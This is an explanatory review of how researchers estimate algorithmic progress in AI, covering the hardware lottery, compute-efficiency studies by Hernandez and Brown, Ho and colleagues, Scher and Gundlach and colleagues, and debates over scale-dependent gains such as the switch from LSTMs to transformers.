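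A news report from the Society of Petroleum Engineers describes similar findings in other areas. In one 2019 study, six of seven neural networks for recommending products or films did no better than much simpler, older programs once the researchers had tuned those properly. Kevin Musgrave of Cornell compared a dozen loss functions for finding similar images and found no gain in accuracy since 2006. If many reported improvements are not real, a field can publish many papers without producing many good ideas.

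### The hardware lottery

Failed methods are no fairer a sample than successful ones, because some may have failed only for lack of suitable hardware. *The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) argues that an idea can win because it suits the available hardware and software rather than because it is better than the alternatives. Its main example is neural networks. Researchers had backpropagation and convolutional networks by the 1980s, but the field did not widely accept deep networks until about three decades later.

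Hooker blames the ordinary processor for much of the delay. It does its multiplications one after another and has to pass all its data through a single channel to and from memory. Some laboratories built parallel computers in the 1980s and 1990s, but many of these were for programs that reason by explicit logical rules, which was then the dominant approach to AI. The dominant programming languages, LISP and Prolog, also suited that approach better than neural networks. Chips designed for neural networks had too few buyers to survive, so neural networks had to wait for graphics chips.

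LeCun (2019) agrees in *Deep Learning Hardware* that the available hardware and software greatly influenced progress in neural networks. The type of chip can matter as much as the number of chips. In 2012 Google used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that learned to recognise cats. Hooker notes that another group did the same task a year later with two processor cores and four graphics chips.

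So a count of FLOP doesn't fully measure how compute limited past researchers. A laboratory could have plenty of processing power and still be unable to test a neural network of useful size. Today's hardware may be holding back other ideas in the same way. Hooker's example is the capsule network, an image classifier that Hinton and two colleagues proposed in 2017 to correct weaknesses in convolutional networks. It runs reasonably well on ordinary processors but very slowly on graphics chips, which work best on large, regular multiplications. Similarly, pruning scattered parameters makes a network smaller without necessarily making it faster on existing chips.

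The argument is hard to test because, as Hooker acknowledges, it is difficult to know whether an idea would have succeeded on different hardware. The capsule network may simply be a worse design. Manufacturers also adapt chips to ideas that have already proved useful, and by 2020 some were adding support for pruned networks. But designing a new chip took two to three years and cost $30 million to $80 million, so an unproven idea had little chance of getting its own.

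Hooker compares breakthroughs to the happy families in Tolstoy's *Anna Karenina*, because many things have to go right and one deficiency is enough for failure. This fits the evidence better than the claim that old ideas lacked only scale. Scale was often necessary but seldom sufficient. No choice of starting weights would have let a 1989 workstation train AlexNet, and even a modern computer could not get He's 30-layer network to learn without the right starting weights.

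## How much of past progress came from each input?

AlexNet needed both scale and better methods, and so did most of the successes that followed. Researchers have tried to measure how much each contributed to AI progress. They can measure compute and data directly, but they usually have to estimate the contribution of algorithms as the improvement that compute and data don't explain. Cunningham and colleagues compare this to the Solow residual, the part of economic growth that economists can't explain by more labour or capital and attribute to better technology. The estimate for algorithms therefore also includes the effects of anything else that nobody measured, such as better training text.

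Researchers have two main ways to estimate how much each input contributed. They can choose a fixed score and track how much compute a system needs to reach it, or they can fit a statistical model to many systems and estimate each input's share of the progress.

### Tracking the compute needed for a fixed score

Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, retrained AlexNet and a series of later image classifiers and counted the operations each needed to reach AlexNet's score on ImageNet. EfficientNet, a Google design from 2019, needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet. It needed 22 times fewer passes through the images, and each pass took half as many operations. The compute needed to reach AlexNet's score had therefore halved about every 16 months. Chips following the original Moore's law would have improved 11-fold over the same seven years.

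The figure of 44 is sensitive to small choices. AlexNet had almost reached its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through the training data, and stopping there would have reduced the figure to 30. Progress also varied by task. In translation, the 2017 transformer needed 61 times less compute to match a 2014 system.

The choice of target is a more serious problem. The count starts only when some system has reached the score, so it leaves out the progress AlexNet made by getting there first. Hernandez and Brown think such firsts account for more algorithmic progress than the savings they measured. They guess that DeepMind's early Atari-playing method might have needed a thousand times as much compute as AlphaGo, or more, to play Go as well.

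Algorithmic progress looks faster when measured against a harder target, since old methods might need almost unlimited compute to reach it. Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, calculated that the compute required for 60 percent accuracy on ImageNet halved every 7.7 months, while the compute required for 88 percent halved every 20 days.

### Dividing the credit with a statistical model

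Erdil and Besiroglu used the published results of about a hundred image classifiers, each at the size its designers had chosen. Their model predicts a classifier's accuracy from its training compute, its number of training images and its year of publication. The year is a proxy for algorithms, so if a 2020 network does better than a 2014 network with the same compute and number of images, they attribute the difference to better methods. They estimate that new methods doubled effective compute every nine months, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 4 to 25 months.

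Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* divides the credit using Shapley values, which average an input's contribution over every order in which compute, data and year could change. It attributes roughly 45 percent of progress to compute, 45 percent to algorithms and 10 percent to data.

Ho and colleagues applied the same approach to 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. They took the loss formula of Hoffmann and colleagues and allowed each parameter and token to contribute more in later years. They estimated that the compute needed for a given loss halved about every eight months, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. The later conference version gives a wider 90 percent interval of 2 to 22 months.

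If this trend held from 2014 to 2023, better methods would have helped as much as increasing compute about 22,000-fold. Compute in large training runs grew about a million-fold in the same period, so it would get a little under 60 percent of the credit, counted in factors of ten. Ho and colleagues call the extrapolation naive and note that they found no gain of even 10,000-fold between any two models in their data. Using Shapley values, they give 60 to 95 percent of the credit to scaling and 5 to 40 percent to algorithms.

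The table shows how much the shares depend on the systems being compared. The scaling columns are compute and images for vision, and parameters and tokens for language.

| Comparison | Algorithms | Compute or parameters | Data |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet to ResNet-50 | 65% | 35% | – |
| AlexNet to a very large Vision Transformer (ViT-e) | 42% | 44% | 15% |
| ResNeXt-101 to BiT-L (both convolutional) | 25% | 50% | 25% |
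| Recurrent network (2012) to LSTM (2016) | 41% | 13% | 47% |
| LSTM (2016) to transformer (2018) | 21% | 79% | 0% |
| Recurrent network (2012) to GPT-3 | 19% | 49% | 32% |
| Transformer (2018) to GPT-2 | 5% | 49% | 46% |

An LSTM is an improved recurrent network, the kind of language model that reads text one word at a time. Replacing it with the transformer was the biggest design change of the period, yet algorithms account for only 21 percent of the estimated progress in that step. This is because the statistical model estimates algorithmic progress from dates alone, so the two years in which the transformer arrived count the same as any other two years. When Ho and colleagues added a separate term for the transformer, they estimated its compute-equivalent gain at about 7, with a confidence interval from 3 to 46, which equals nearly two years of average progress.

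### What if some laboratories have better methods than others?

Using the year as a measure of how good algorithms are also assumes that all laboratories have equally good methods at any one time. Whitfill (2025) argues in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* that the quality of methods differs between laboratories and affects how much compute and data each one chooses to use.

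If the laboratories with the best methods also have the most data, the statistical model attributes some of the methods' effect to data and underestimates algorithmic progress. But laboratories with better methods might instead use less data, because they can beat their rivals without more, and then the model overestimates algorithmic progress. In Whitfill's simulations, where true progress was 45 percent a year, the model estimated 16.5 percent when the correlation between data and methods was 0.5, and 93 percent when it was −0.5.

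Whitfill has some evidence that Ho and colleagues' estimate of the rate of progress is too high. Experiments that keep the method fixed put β, the exponent that sets how fast the data penalty shrinks, at about 0.37, while Ho and colleagues' fit gave about 0.04. Ho and colleagues calculate the rate by dividing the yearly improvement by β, so a β nine times too small makes the rate nine times too high. Applying that correction to the whole trend would lengthen the halving time from eight months to six years. Whitfill presents this only as a first pass, since the two results could differ for many reasons. Ho and colleagues attribute their low exponent to the scale of the models in their data.

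Estimating each developer's efficiency separately gives a partial answer. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, did this for 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025, using scores on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects. They found that methods shared across the field became 7.5 times more efficient between early 2023 and late 2024. Companies differed far more. Microsoft, which made mostly small models, got about 60 times as much out of its compute as small developers did. Even within one company, some models were more than 40 times as efficient as others. These differences within companies could still bias the results if they are correlated with compute.

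For the best models, compute mattered most. Between Meta's Llama 2 and OpenAI's GPT-4.5, the top score rose from 30 to 85 percent and training compute grew about 5,000-fold. On the logarithmic scale that Mertens and colleagues used, the score rose by 2.5 points. They credit compute with 2.9 points, which is more than the entire improvement. They also credit shared methods with 0.7 and the companies' own methods with 0.3, and subtract 1.3 because GPT-4.5 was inefficient by OpenAI's standards. GPT-4.5's training compute is uncertain because OpenAI has not published the model's size, so the researchers relied on an outsider's estimate. But compute was still the main factor when they left such models out.

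Among weaker models, by contrast, Google's Flan-UL2 scored 17 percent, and Nvidia's Minitron 4B later scored 18 percent with a fiftieth of the compute. When Mertens and colleagues included small developers, the compute needed to reach this level fell almost 8,000-fold.

### Catching up and moving ahead

Minitron shows why such savings can mislead. Nvidia made it by pruning a model with 15 billion parameters, then training what remained to imitate the original. Training the original took about 7 × 10^23 FLOP, roughly six times as much as Flan-UL2. The fiftyfold saving excludes that compute, and Nvidia could achieve it only because a stronger model already existed.

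Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute uses the term "catch-up progress" for the decline in the compute needed to reach an existing capability. Progress at the frontier is the improvement that better methods bring to the best models at a given level of compute. *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress* (2024) draws a similar distinction between the extra compute that 2020 methods would need to match 2024 performance and the compute that 2024 methods save in matching 2020 performance. The two are equal only if the new methods save the same proportion of compute at every scale.

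Catch-up progress is easier to measure because both systems being compared exist. It may also be faster, since later developers know the goal is possible and can train on the output of a stronger model, which a laboratory at the frontier doesn't have. But if adding compute brings little improvement at the frontier, old methods might need enormous amounts of compute to match a new model, and frontier progress would then be larger than catch-up progress.

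In *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, Scher (2025) used models from 2023 to 2025 to track the least compute anyone had used to reach each of a dozen levels on an index that averages ten benchmarks. This compute fell by a median of 16-fold a year, and by about 60-fold in an average that gave more weight to the levels he trusted most. For example, Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B did better than the company's Qwen2.5-72B, released seven and a half months earlier, with about a tenth of the compute.

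The rates for individual levels ranged from 2-fold to 30,000-fold a year. The highest came from a level that xAI's Grok 3 reached first, using a great deal of compute. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached it about a week later with much less, and Scher acknowledges that nobody improved algorithms tenfold in that week. When he removed Grok 3 and another very large model, the average rate fell from 57 to 44 and the median stayed at 16. His figures cover only training, so they leave out the additional compute that newer models use to reason before they answer. Scher's overall estimate of catch-up progress is 20-fold a year, with an 80 percent range of 2 to 200.

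*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) gives a lower estimate, with its main approach finding a saving of about 6-fold a year. The paper combines 38 benchmarks into one scale to compare models that had never taken the same test. To separate the effect of compute from that of better methods, it relies on 12 Llama models from three generations, so the result depends heavily on how Meta's models improved with size.

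Anson Ho, a lead author of both this paper and the 2024 study, reviewed the evidence for Epoch AI in February 2026. He called Whitfill's objection "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal" to his earlier work, but doubted it was a coincidence that several methods pointed to rapid progress. His best guess was that the compute needed for a given capability falls 10-fold a year, with an 80 percent range of 2- to 50-fold. He added that this guess might change from day to day.

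| Study | What it tracked | Period | Compute saving per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | Reaching AlexNet's score | 2012–2019 | 1.7-fold |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | Image classification | 2012–2022 | 2.5-fold |
| Ho and colleagues | Language model pretraining | 2012–2023 | 3-fold |
| Mertens and colleagues | Methods shared by all developers | 2022–2025 | 3- to 4-fold |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues | 38 benchmarks combined | to 2025 | 6-fold |
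| Scher | Catching up with an existing score | 2023–2025 | 16- to 60-fold |

The rising numbers don't prove that progress has sped up, because each study measured something different. The later studies include some gains from post-training, which Ho and colleagues deliberately left out in 2024.

Ho's range is also too wide to settle whether compute or software contributed more. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts growth in the compute of the largest training runs at about fivefold a year. On a logarithmic scale, software would then account for 30 percent of the combined progress if it improved 2-fold a year, 59 percent at 10-fold, and 71 percent at 50-fold.

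### Were there really that many new algorithms?

Ho's best guess is that efficiency improved 10-fold a year, which would make DeepSeek-V3's methods about a million times more efficient than those of GPT-2, released almost six years earlier. But he points out that both models are transformers, and their designs aren't different enough to explain such a gain. He thinks much of it came from better data, and much of the rest from a few methods whose advantage grows with compute.

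Steven Byrnes, who believes that AI still lacks a key learning algorithm, goes further in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026). He accepts that the transformer made a huge difference, but estimates that all later improvements to the core learning method add up to less than a factor of 10 since 2018, or about 30 percent a year. He credits the largest, the mixture-of-experts design (in which each token passes through only part of the network), with a factor of 2 or 3. He estimates that five other well-known changes together add a factor of less than 1.5, and allows another factor of 2 for anything he may have missed.

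Byrnes attributes the remaining progress to better data, engineering that makes fuller use of the chips, and changes that let models handle longer texts or gave them abilities, such as extended reasoning, that are hard to express as a saving in compute. The engineering gains are limited because nobody can use more than 100 percent of a chip. He thinks Ho and colleagues' eight-month figure mostly reflects the transformer's growing advantage over older networks as developers scaled it up, and that fitting a trend to this growth makes it look like a steady supply of new ideas.

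He also doubts a 2025 guess by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that methods were improving about fourfold a year. Byrnes reckons that this implies at least a 3,000-fold gain over seven years, and suspects that Amodei counts some gains twice. For example, a company might buy more chips and find that the difficulty of connecting them lowers the share of their computing power it can use from 60 to 40 percent. If its engineers get the share back to 60 percent, they could call that a 1.5-fold improvement in software. But anyone who also counts the new chips as if the share had never fallen is counting that gain twice. Byrnes admits that he has never trained a language model, while Amodei has done so for years and knows about unpublished methods.

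As a check, Byrnes looked at nanochat, a small language model that Andrej Karpathy built to be cheap to train. It matches GPT-2 on a set of knowledge and reasoning tests and costs $73 to train, compared with about $43,000 for GPT-2 in 2019. Byrnes suggests that this 600-fold saving might be the product of a factor of 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from better learning methods, 2.5 from engineering and 8 from better data.

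Only the total was measured, but a rough count of operations supports part of Byrnes's breakdown. Karpathy used eight H100 chips for three hours. At half their top speed, they would perform about 4 × 10^19 operations, roughly 1/45 of the number used to train GPT-2. That is close to the 40-fold reduction Byrnes attributes to learning methods and data combined. If the required compute had halved every eight months for seven years, it would have fallen more than 1,400-fold.

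This shows that the trend Ho and colleagues describe doesn't apply equally at every scale. It doesn't refute them, because GPT-2's performance is now a very easy target and Karpathy's model may not be the most efficient possible. The result also fits Byrnes's view that new learning algorithms are only a modest part of the total, although his split between algorithms and data is a guess.

### Why a large share doesn't make an input the bottleneck

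These percentages describe what changed between two systems, so an input that stayed the same gets 0%, even if researchers badly needed more of it. Data gets 0% for the progress from AlexNet to ResNet-50 because both networks trained on the same ImageNet competition images. The field could still have benefited from more images, since the Vision Transformer later did much better with more of them.

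Conversely, an input can account for all past progress and no longer be the best one to increase. Suppose a laboratory has kept its training text at 1.4 trillion tokens while increasing the size of its models from 70 billion to 700 billion parameters. By the corrected loss formula, its loss has fallen from 1.974 to 1.929, entirely because of the added parameters. Doubling the parameters again would lower the loss by 0.008. Using the same compute to double the text instead would lower it by 0.017, so text is now the bottleneck even though it contributed nothing to past progress.

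Each input's share of past progress also doesn't show what would have happened if one input had been scarce. Mertens and colleagues warn that progress at the frontier may slow considerably if compute grows more slowly. That follows if methods keep improving only at their past rate. But laboratories bought chips partly because scaling reliably improved their models, and with fewer chips they might have put more effort into methods.

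Progress credited to algorithms can also depend on compute, because researchers use compute to search for better methods. Josephson reports that the largest algorithmic advances needed a lot of compute to develop and test. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* adds that the apparent gains from algorithms would have been much smaller if training compute had not grown.

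Whitfill suggests assigning compute or methods to training runs at random, instead of relying on what laboratories happened to choose. Researchers could then directly measure how much increasing one input helps when the others stay fixed.

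## Do better algorithms pay off more as compute grows?

Researchers can also measure algorithmic progress by training models with and without a particular improvement and comparing how much compute each needs. Gundlach and colleagues did this for language models to find out which inventions produced the 22,000-fold gain that Ho and colleagues had estimated. Most of the inventions they tested saved less than half of the compute. They estimated by extrapolation that most of the gain came from two changes that became more valuable as developers used more compute: the switch from LSTMs to transformers and a better balance between parameters and training text.

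### Many small gains

Gundlach and colleagues began with ablations, experiments that remove or replace one component of a system to measure what it contributed. They started from a modern transformer with 3.6 million parameters, about one four-hundredth the size of GPT-2, and replaced one component at a time. For each version, they retuned the size of the training steps and measured the compute needed to reach a loss of 5.3.

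| Change | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|
| Rescaling the numbers before each layer's calculation instead of after it | 1.87 |
| AdamW instead of an older rule for adjusting parameters (SGD) | 1.67 |
| A newer way of marking word order (rotary encoding) | 1.44 |
| A newer activation function (SwiGLU) | 1.17 |
| A simpler form of rescaling (RMSNorm) | 1.09 |
| A different schedule for the size of training steps | less than 1.05 |

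These gains do not simply multiply. Gundlach and colleagues built a "retro" transformer with four older parts, roughly following the original 2017 design. Multiplying the separate gains predicted that the modern version would be 3.55 times as efficient, but the fitted curves showed only 1.33 times. Comparing individual training runs instead gave 2.7 times, so the size of the shortfall is uncertain. The researchers suggest that the parts of a modern transformer suit one another, so replacing one with an older part does more harm than the older part did in its original setting.

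All the tested changes together, including the switch from an LSTM to a transformer, gave a 7.9-fold gain at this small scale. Other research provides estimates for three untested changes: a factor of 2 for mixture-of-experts designs, 3 for better data and 1.6 for better ways of splitting text into tokens. Including these brings the total to about 76-fold, which is still almost 300 times too small to explain a 22,000-fold gain.

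### Transformers against LSTMs

The team then tested whether the gains grow with compute by training LSTMs with 1.6 million to 20.5 million parameters and transformers with 1.6 million to 29 million on the same collection of web text. An LSTM stores earlier text in a fixed-size summary that it updates with each token, whereas a transformer can directly access every earlier token in its context window.

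They subtracted 1.9 from each loss, their estimate of the loss that even an ideal predictor would have. To the best results at each level of compute, they fitted these curves:

LSTM: L − 1.9 = 39.7/C^0.067

Transformer: L − 1.9 = 86.2/C^0.093

The larger exponent means the transformer's loss falls faster as compute grows. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a transformer to bring the reducible part of the loss (the part above 1.9) down to 3.4, and 29 times as much to bring it down to 2.5. The curves imply a gap of about 77 times at the compute typical of 2017.

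The retro transformer had an exponent of 0.089, close to the modern transformer's 0.093, so nearly all of the steepening came from the original transformer rather than from later refinements. Training a transformer with SGD instead of AdamW made little difference to the slope.

### Why the gain grows

Suppose the reducible loss is A/C^a under an old method and B/C^b under a new one. A model trained by the new method with compute C reaches a reducible loss of B/C^b. To match it, the old method needs an amount of compute C′ such that:

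A/C′^a = B/C^b

Solving for C′ gives:

C′ = (A/B)^(1/a) × C^(b/a)

Dividing by C gives the compute-equivalent gain:

gain = (A/B)^(1/a) × C^(b/a − 1)

If the exponents a and b are equal, the power of C is zero and the gain is the same at every scale. If b is larger than a, the gain grows with compute. For the LSTM and the transformer, b/a − 1 is about 0.39, so every tenfold increase in compute multiplies the gain by about 2.4.

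The small difference between exponents of 0.067 and 0.093 matters a lot because when a curve is nearly flat, even a slight improvement takes an enormous amount of compute. Halving the reducible loss takes about 1,700 times as much compute with a transformer (exponent 0.093) and about 31,000 times as much with an LSTM (exponent 0.067).

### How to divide compute between parameters and text

The other scale-dependent change corrected earlier advice about model size. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues recommended using most additional compute to train larger models. They estimated that the best number of parameters grows as C^0.73 and the best number of training tokens as C^0.27, where C is compute. By that estimate, a developer with ten times as much compute should use 5.4 times as many parameters and 1.9 times as many tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues concluded in 2022 that the two should grow about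 equally, each by a factor of roughly 3.2 for the same increase in compute.

Gundlach and colleagues calculated the value of this correction instead of measuring it. They assumed that Hoffmann and colleagues' loss formula was true, worked out the loss of a model that followed Kaplan and colleagues' advice, and then calculated how much compute a model with the better balance would have needed to reach the same loss. The table shows values from their equation.

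| Training compute (FLOP) | Gain from the better balance |
|---|---|
| 10^19 | 1.0 |
| 10^20 | 1.2 |
| 10^21 | 1.8 |
| 10^22 | 3.4 |
| 10^23 | 7.3 |

The two recipes are equally good at 10^19 FLOP, but they diverge above that because the older one adds training text too slowly as compute grows. At 10^22 FLOP, the older recipe produces a model with about 41 billion parameters trained on 40 billion tokens, or about one token per parameter, compared with twenty for Chinchilla.

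*Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024) traced the mistake to three details of the original experiments. The researchers reproduced a law close to Kaplan and colleagues', then corrected these details one at a time. Counting the compute used by the network's last layer lowered the exponent for parameters to 0.70. Kaplan and colleagues had also started every run with a warmup, a period of smaller training steps, of 1.6 billion tokens regardless of the model's size. Correcting this lowered the exponent to 0.60. Tuning the training settings lowered it to 0.52, close to Hoffmann and colleagues' result.

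Byrnes suggests in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* that nobody corrected the error sooner because it did little harm until training runs became very large, and because looking for it meant paying for many large runs. The table is consistent with the first reason.

### What the total consists of

Gundlach and colleagues extended their curves to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, their estimate of a typical compute budget for a notable model in 2023. They combined the results with the calculated gain from the better balance and, from other research, a twofold gain for mixture-of-experts designs.

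| Change | Gain at 2023 compute | Share of the total, in factors of ten |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer, with the older balance | 352 | 72% |
| Better balance of parameters and text | 3.7 | 16% |
| Everything else | 2.6 | 12% |
| Total | about 3,360 | 100% |

The two scale-dependent changes make up 88 percent of the total on this logarithmic scale. Spread over the years from 2012 to 2023, the total amounts to progress of about 2.1-fold a year, and it is still 6.5 times smaller than 22,000. The team suggests that better data, inventions it did not test, or an error in the exponents could account for the difference. (Commentators often quote a gain of more than 20,000 from this paper. That figure comes from an earlier version, which extended the curves to 2025 and to about 10^23 FLOP.)

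At 10^16 FLOP, by contrast, the researchers estimate that all the algorithmic progress together could have raised efficiency only about 20-fold. Moore's law would have improved hardware 32-fold in ten years, so a developer with a small computer gained less from a decade of new algorithms than from new chips. Developers with the largest computers gained thousands of times as much efficiency.

### The choice of baseline

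When the gains from better algorithms grow with compute, the speed of algorithmic progress depends on the old method used for comparison. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with a series of mixture-of-experts transformers, each using more compute than the last but the same design and method.

Relative to LSTMs, these models appear to become about 63 percent more efficient every year, which is roughly what the formula above predicts when compute grows about fourfold a year. They have a constant twofold advantage over dense transformers, in which every token passes through the whole network, so by that comparison their efficiency grows by 0 percent a year. Both figures are correct, but only the second applies to a developer who already uses transformers.

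This supports Byrnes's view that Ho and colleagues' trend mostly reflects the transformer's growing advantage over older networks. A forecast based on that trend could overestimate future gains for developers who already use transformers and have nothing comparable to switch to.

The same objection doesn't apply to Mertens and colleagues' estimate, because their data begin in late 2022, when nearly everyone already used transformers. Better data and training after the pretraining stage may account for much of the progress they found.

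### How far can the results be trusted?

The final experiments took three days on eight V100 chips, a model from 2017. By the rule C ≈ 6 × N × D, with 40 tokens per parameter, the largest LSTM run used about 10^17 FLOP and the largest transformer run about 2 × 10^17. Gundlach and colleagues extended the curves to 2023 compute, which is about 100,000 times as much. Even the 29-fold gap involves some extrapolation, because the fitted curve implies that an LSTM would need roughly 8 × 10^17 FLOP to reach that loss.

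Extrapolating that far turns a small error in the slope into a large error in the result. When the researchers made the difference between the two exponents 25 percent smaller or larger, keeping the LSTM's loss at 10^16 FLOP as measured, the total gain ranged from 485 to 35,860. The two scale-dependent changes still made up most of the gain, so that conclusion is more secure than the figure of 3,360.

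The calculation for parameters and text also uses Hoffmann and colleagues' original constants. With the corrected ones, the gain at 2023 compute is about 2.4 instead of 3.7. The total wouldn't change, because the team divided the measured advantage of a well-balanced transformer between the architecture and the balance, but more of it would be attributed to the architecture. It is also unclear how many developers followed the older advice.

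Another problem is that researchers have spent years learning how to scale transformers and much less time on LSTMs. Gundlach and colleagues tried to give the LSTM a fair chance. They tuned its training steps separately, found that one layer worked better than two at every size, and removed dropout, which lowered a small LSTM's loss from 6.5 to 5.9. But they acknowledge that more thorough tuning at every size might have improved the LSTM's slope. They also took several settings from a 2017 study, including one that passed the correction signal back through only 32 tokens at a time, while the transformers trained on stretches of 128.

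How recurrent networks compare with transformers depends heavily on the recurrent design. In *xLSTM Scaling Laws*, Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025) studied a newer one, the xLSTM. They trained 672 models with 80 million to 7 billion parameters, using between 2.8 × 10^18 and 8.5 × 10^22 FLOP each. Across that range, xLSTMs had a lower loss than dense transformers trained with the same compute. An xLSTM's recurrent step takes less compute than a transformer's comparison of every token with every other, which leaves more for a larger network.

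Three of the paper's five authors work at the company that develops the xLSTM, including Sepp Hochreiter, one of the LSTM's inventors, and the comparison used a fairly old transformer design from 2023. Still, the result makes it doubtful that recurrence held LSTMs back. The xLSTM borrows a good deal from the transformer, such as alternating layers that mix information between tokens with layers that process each token separately, and it can train on many tokens at once. Lacking these features may have hurt the original LSTM more than being unable to look back at every word.

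Counting FLOP also leaves out a practical advantage of transformers. An ordinary LSTM has to process tokens one at a time, so it can't use a modern chip's full capacity as easily as a transformer can, even when both perform the same number of operations. The gap in time and money was therefore probably larger than the gap in compute.

Data is the largest omission from the experiments. All the models trained on the same text, so the results can't show the contribution of better text or whether its value changes with scale. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Ho objects to this omission and to the long extrapolation, but still gives the results considerable weight.

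There may also be more scale-dependent methods than the team counted. Forethought cites two studies that found the advantage of mixture-of-experts models over dense models keeps growing with compute. One estimated a 7-fold gain at 10^22 FLOP and the other a 20-fold gain at 10^20 FLOP. Their estimated growth rates differ, but both gains are larger than the constant factor of 2 that Gundlach and colleagues used. If the small difference in slope between the retro and modern transformers is real, it would also nearly double the modern one's advantage from 10^16 to 10^22 FLOP.

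### A test at two sizes

Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, also tried to separate improvements that need scale (compute-dependent) from those that don't (compute-independent). From published results, they estimated gains of 20 to 50 for the transformer and 7 to 11 for mixture-of-experts designs, and classed both as compute-dependent. The improvements they classed as compute-independent had gains of less than 2.

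They then trained small versions of GPT-2 with 50 million and 110 million parameters. Layer normalisation rescales the numbers inside the network, and FlashAttention rearranges a transformer's calculations so that the chip spends less time moving data. In sparse attention, the network relates each token to only some of the earlier ones. In multi-query attention, parts of the network that would normally each store their own information about earlier tokens share one copy.

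| Change | Authors' class | Gain at 50 million parameters | Gain at 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer normalisation | Independent | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary encoding | Independent | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| FlashAttention | Independent | 1.06 | 1.00 |
| All three together | Independent | 3.48 | 1.80 |
| Multi-query attention | Dependent | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention | Dependent | 0.52 | 0.96 |

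Sanderson and colleagues conclude that the results support their classification, because multi-query and sparse attention hurt the smaller model but barely hurt the larger one. But neither method produced a gain at either size. The combined gain from the changes classified as compute-independent also depended on size, falling by about half when the model roughly doubled in size. Two sizes are too few to establish a trend, and the researchers stopped every run after 50,000 of the roughly 600,000 steps needed for full training.

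Two of the published gains also contradict the losses reported beside them. At 110 million parameters, multi-query attention reached a loss of 3.535 and sparse attention 3.418, both better than the unmodified model's 3.542. By the paper's definition, a model that beats the baseline with the same compute must have a gain of at least 1, but both published gains are below 1.

The test of multi-query attention has a more basic flaw. It measures only training loss, but the method is meant to make a trained model generate text faster and with less memory. Training loss doesn't reflect that benefit at any scale. When Google introduced the method in 2019, it cut the time to generate a token from 46 to 3.8 microseconds, while translation quality stayed about the same.

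Researchers can also work out on paper how much memory multi-query attention will save in a model of any size, without needing a large model to test it. Sharing one copy of the stored information among, say, 32 parts of the network cuts the memory for it to 1/32 of what it was. Researchers therefore didn't necessarily need large experiments to discover the method, even if it became popular only when models grew large.

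### Can small experiments find good ideas?

An improvement that pays off mainly in large models may still be visible in small ones. In experiments by Gundlach and colleagues, for example, the transformer was already about eight times as efficient as an LSTM in models with a few million parameters. Researchers could tell that they should switch without seeing the 352-fold gain.

In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) estimated how much compute researchers used to develop 36 pretraining innovations that went into Meta's Llama 3 or DeepSeek-V3, two leading open models of 2024. For each innovation, he added up the compute for every experiment in the paper that introduced it. About half of the innovations needed no more compute than training GPT-2 did, and about half needed no more than eight H100 chips. The experiments in the original transformer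 paper took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP, a fiftieth of GPT-2's training compute.

Josephson, who co-wrote *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, claims that the largest advances took a lot of compute to develop. These figures contradict that claim for the transformer. But it took years of training larger and larger models to validate how far the transformer's advantage would extend.

Barnett's count probably understates how much compute innovation took. It includes only published experiments, so it leaves out failed attempts, the many other ideas that researchers tried and abandoned, and everything that companies kept secret. It also leaves out later work to confirm that an idea held up in larger models. On the other hand, researchers with less compute might have made do with smaller experiments, so they may have used more than they needed.

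The correction to Kaplan and colleagues' advice shows that researchers can use far more compute to make a discovery than it requires. Barnett estimates that Hoffmann and colleagues used about 10^23 FLOP to establish the correction, more than 2,000 times as much as the transformer paper. But *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* reached nearly the same answer with about the same model sizes and compute as Kaplan and colleagues had used. Carefully designed small experiments could therefore have revealed the mistake, but researchers had much less reason to look for it before large models made it expensive.

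Barnett found that the compute used to develop innovations grew about 2.5-fold a year, excluding the quarter of innovations that needed almost none. Several recent ones, including DeepSeek's mixture-of-experts design, took more than 10^23 FLOP. This may mean that ideas that need little compute are running out, or that researchers use more compute because they have it.

People who build the largest models often say that small experiments are unreliable. Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale." A company about to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a training run has good reason to test a new idea near full size first. Narang and colleagues retested published changes to the transformer and found that most brought no benefit, which supports Paino's caution, although they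 tested at only one main size.

A laboratory can reduce the risk by training models at several sizes and extrapolating the results to larger ones. OpenAI predicted parts of GPT-4's performance from models trained with at most a thousandth of its compute. Extrapolation works best when the larger model is trained with the same method. A new method's results can improve promisingly with size in small models and then stop improving that way, or the method can need different settings at each size. Researchers can't know this in advance by extrapolating.

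Tom Davidson has argued that if algorithmic progress required tests at nearly full scale, it should have slowed, because the largest runs have become so expensive that the world can afford fewer of them. Josephson replies that leading laboratories' "small" experiments have grown too, and now use dozens or hundreds of H100 chips. A company whose total compute grows as fast as its largest run can also keep running the same number of experiments at a fixed fraction of that size, such as a thousandth. So the lack of a slowdown doesn't show how large the experiments have to be.

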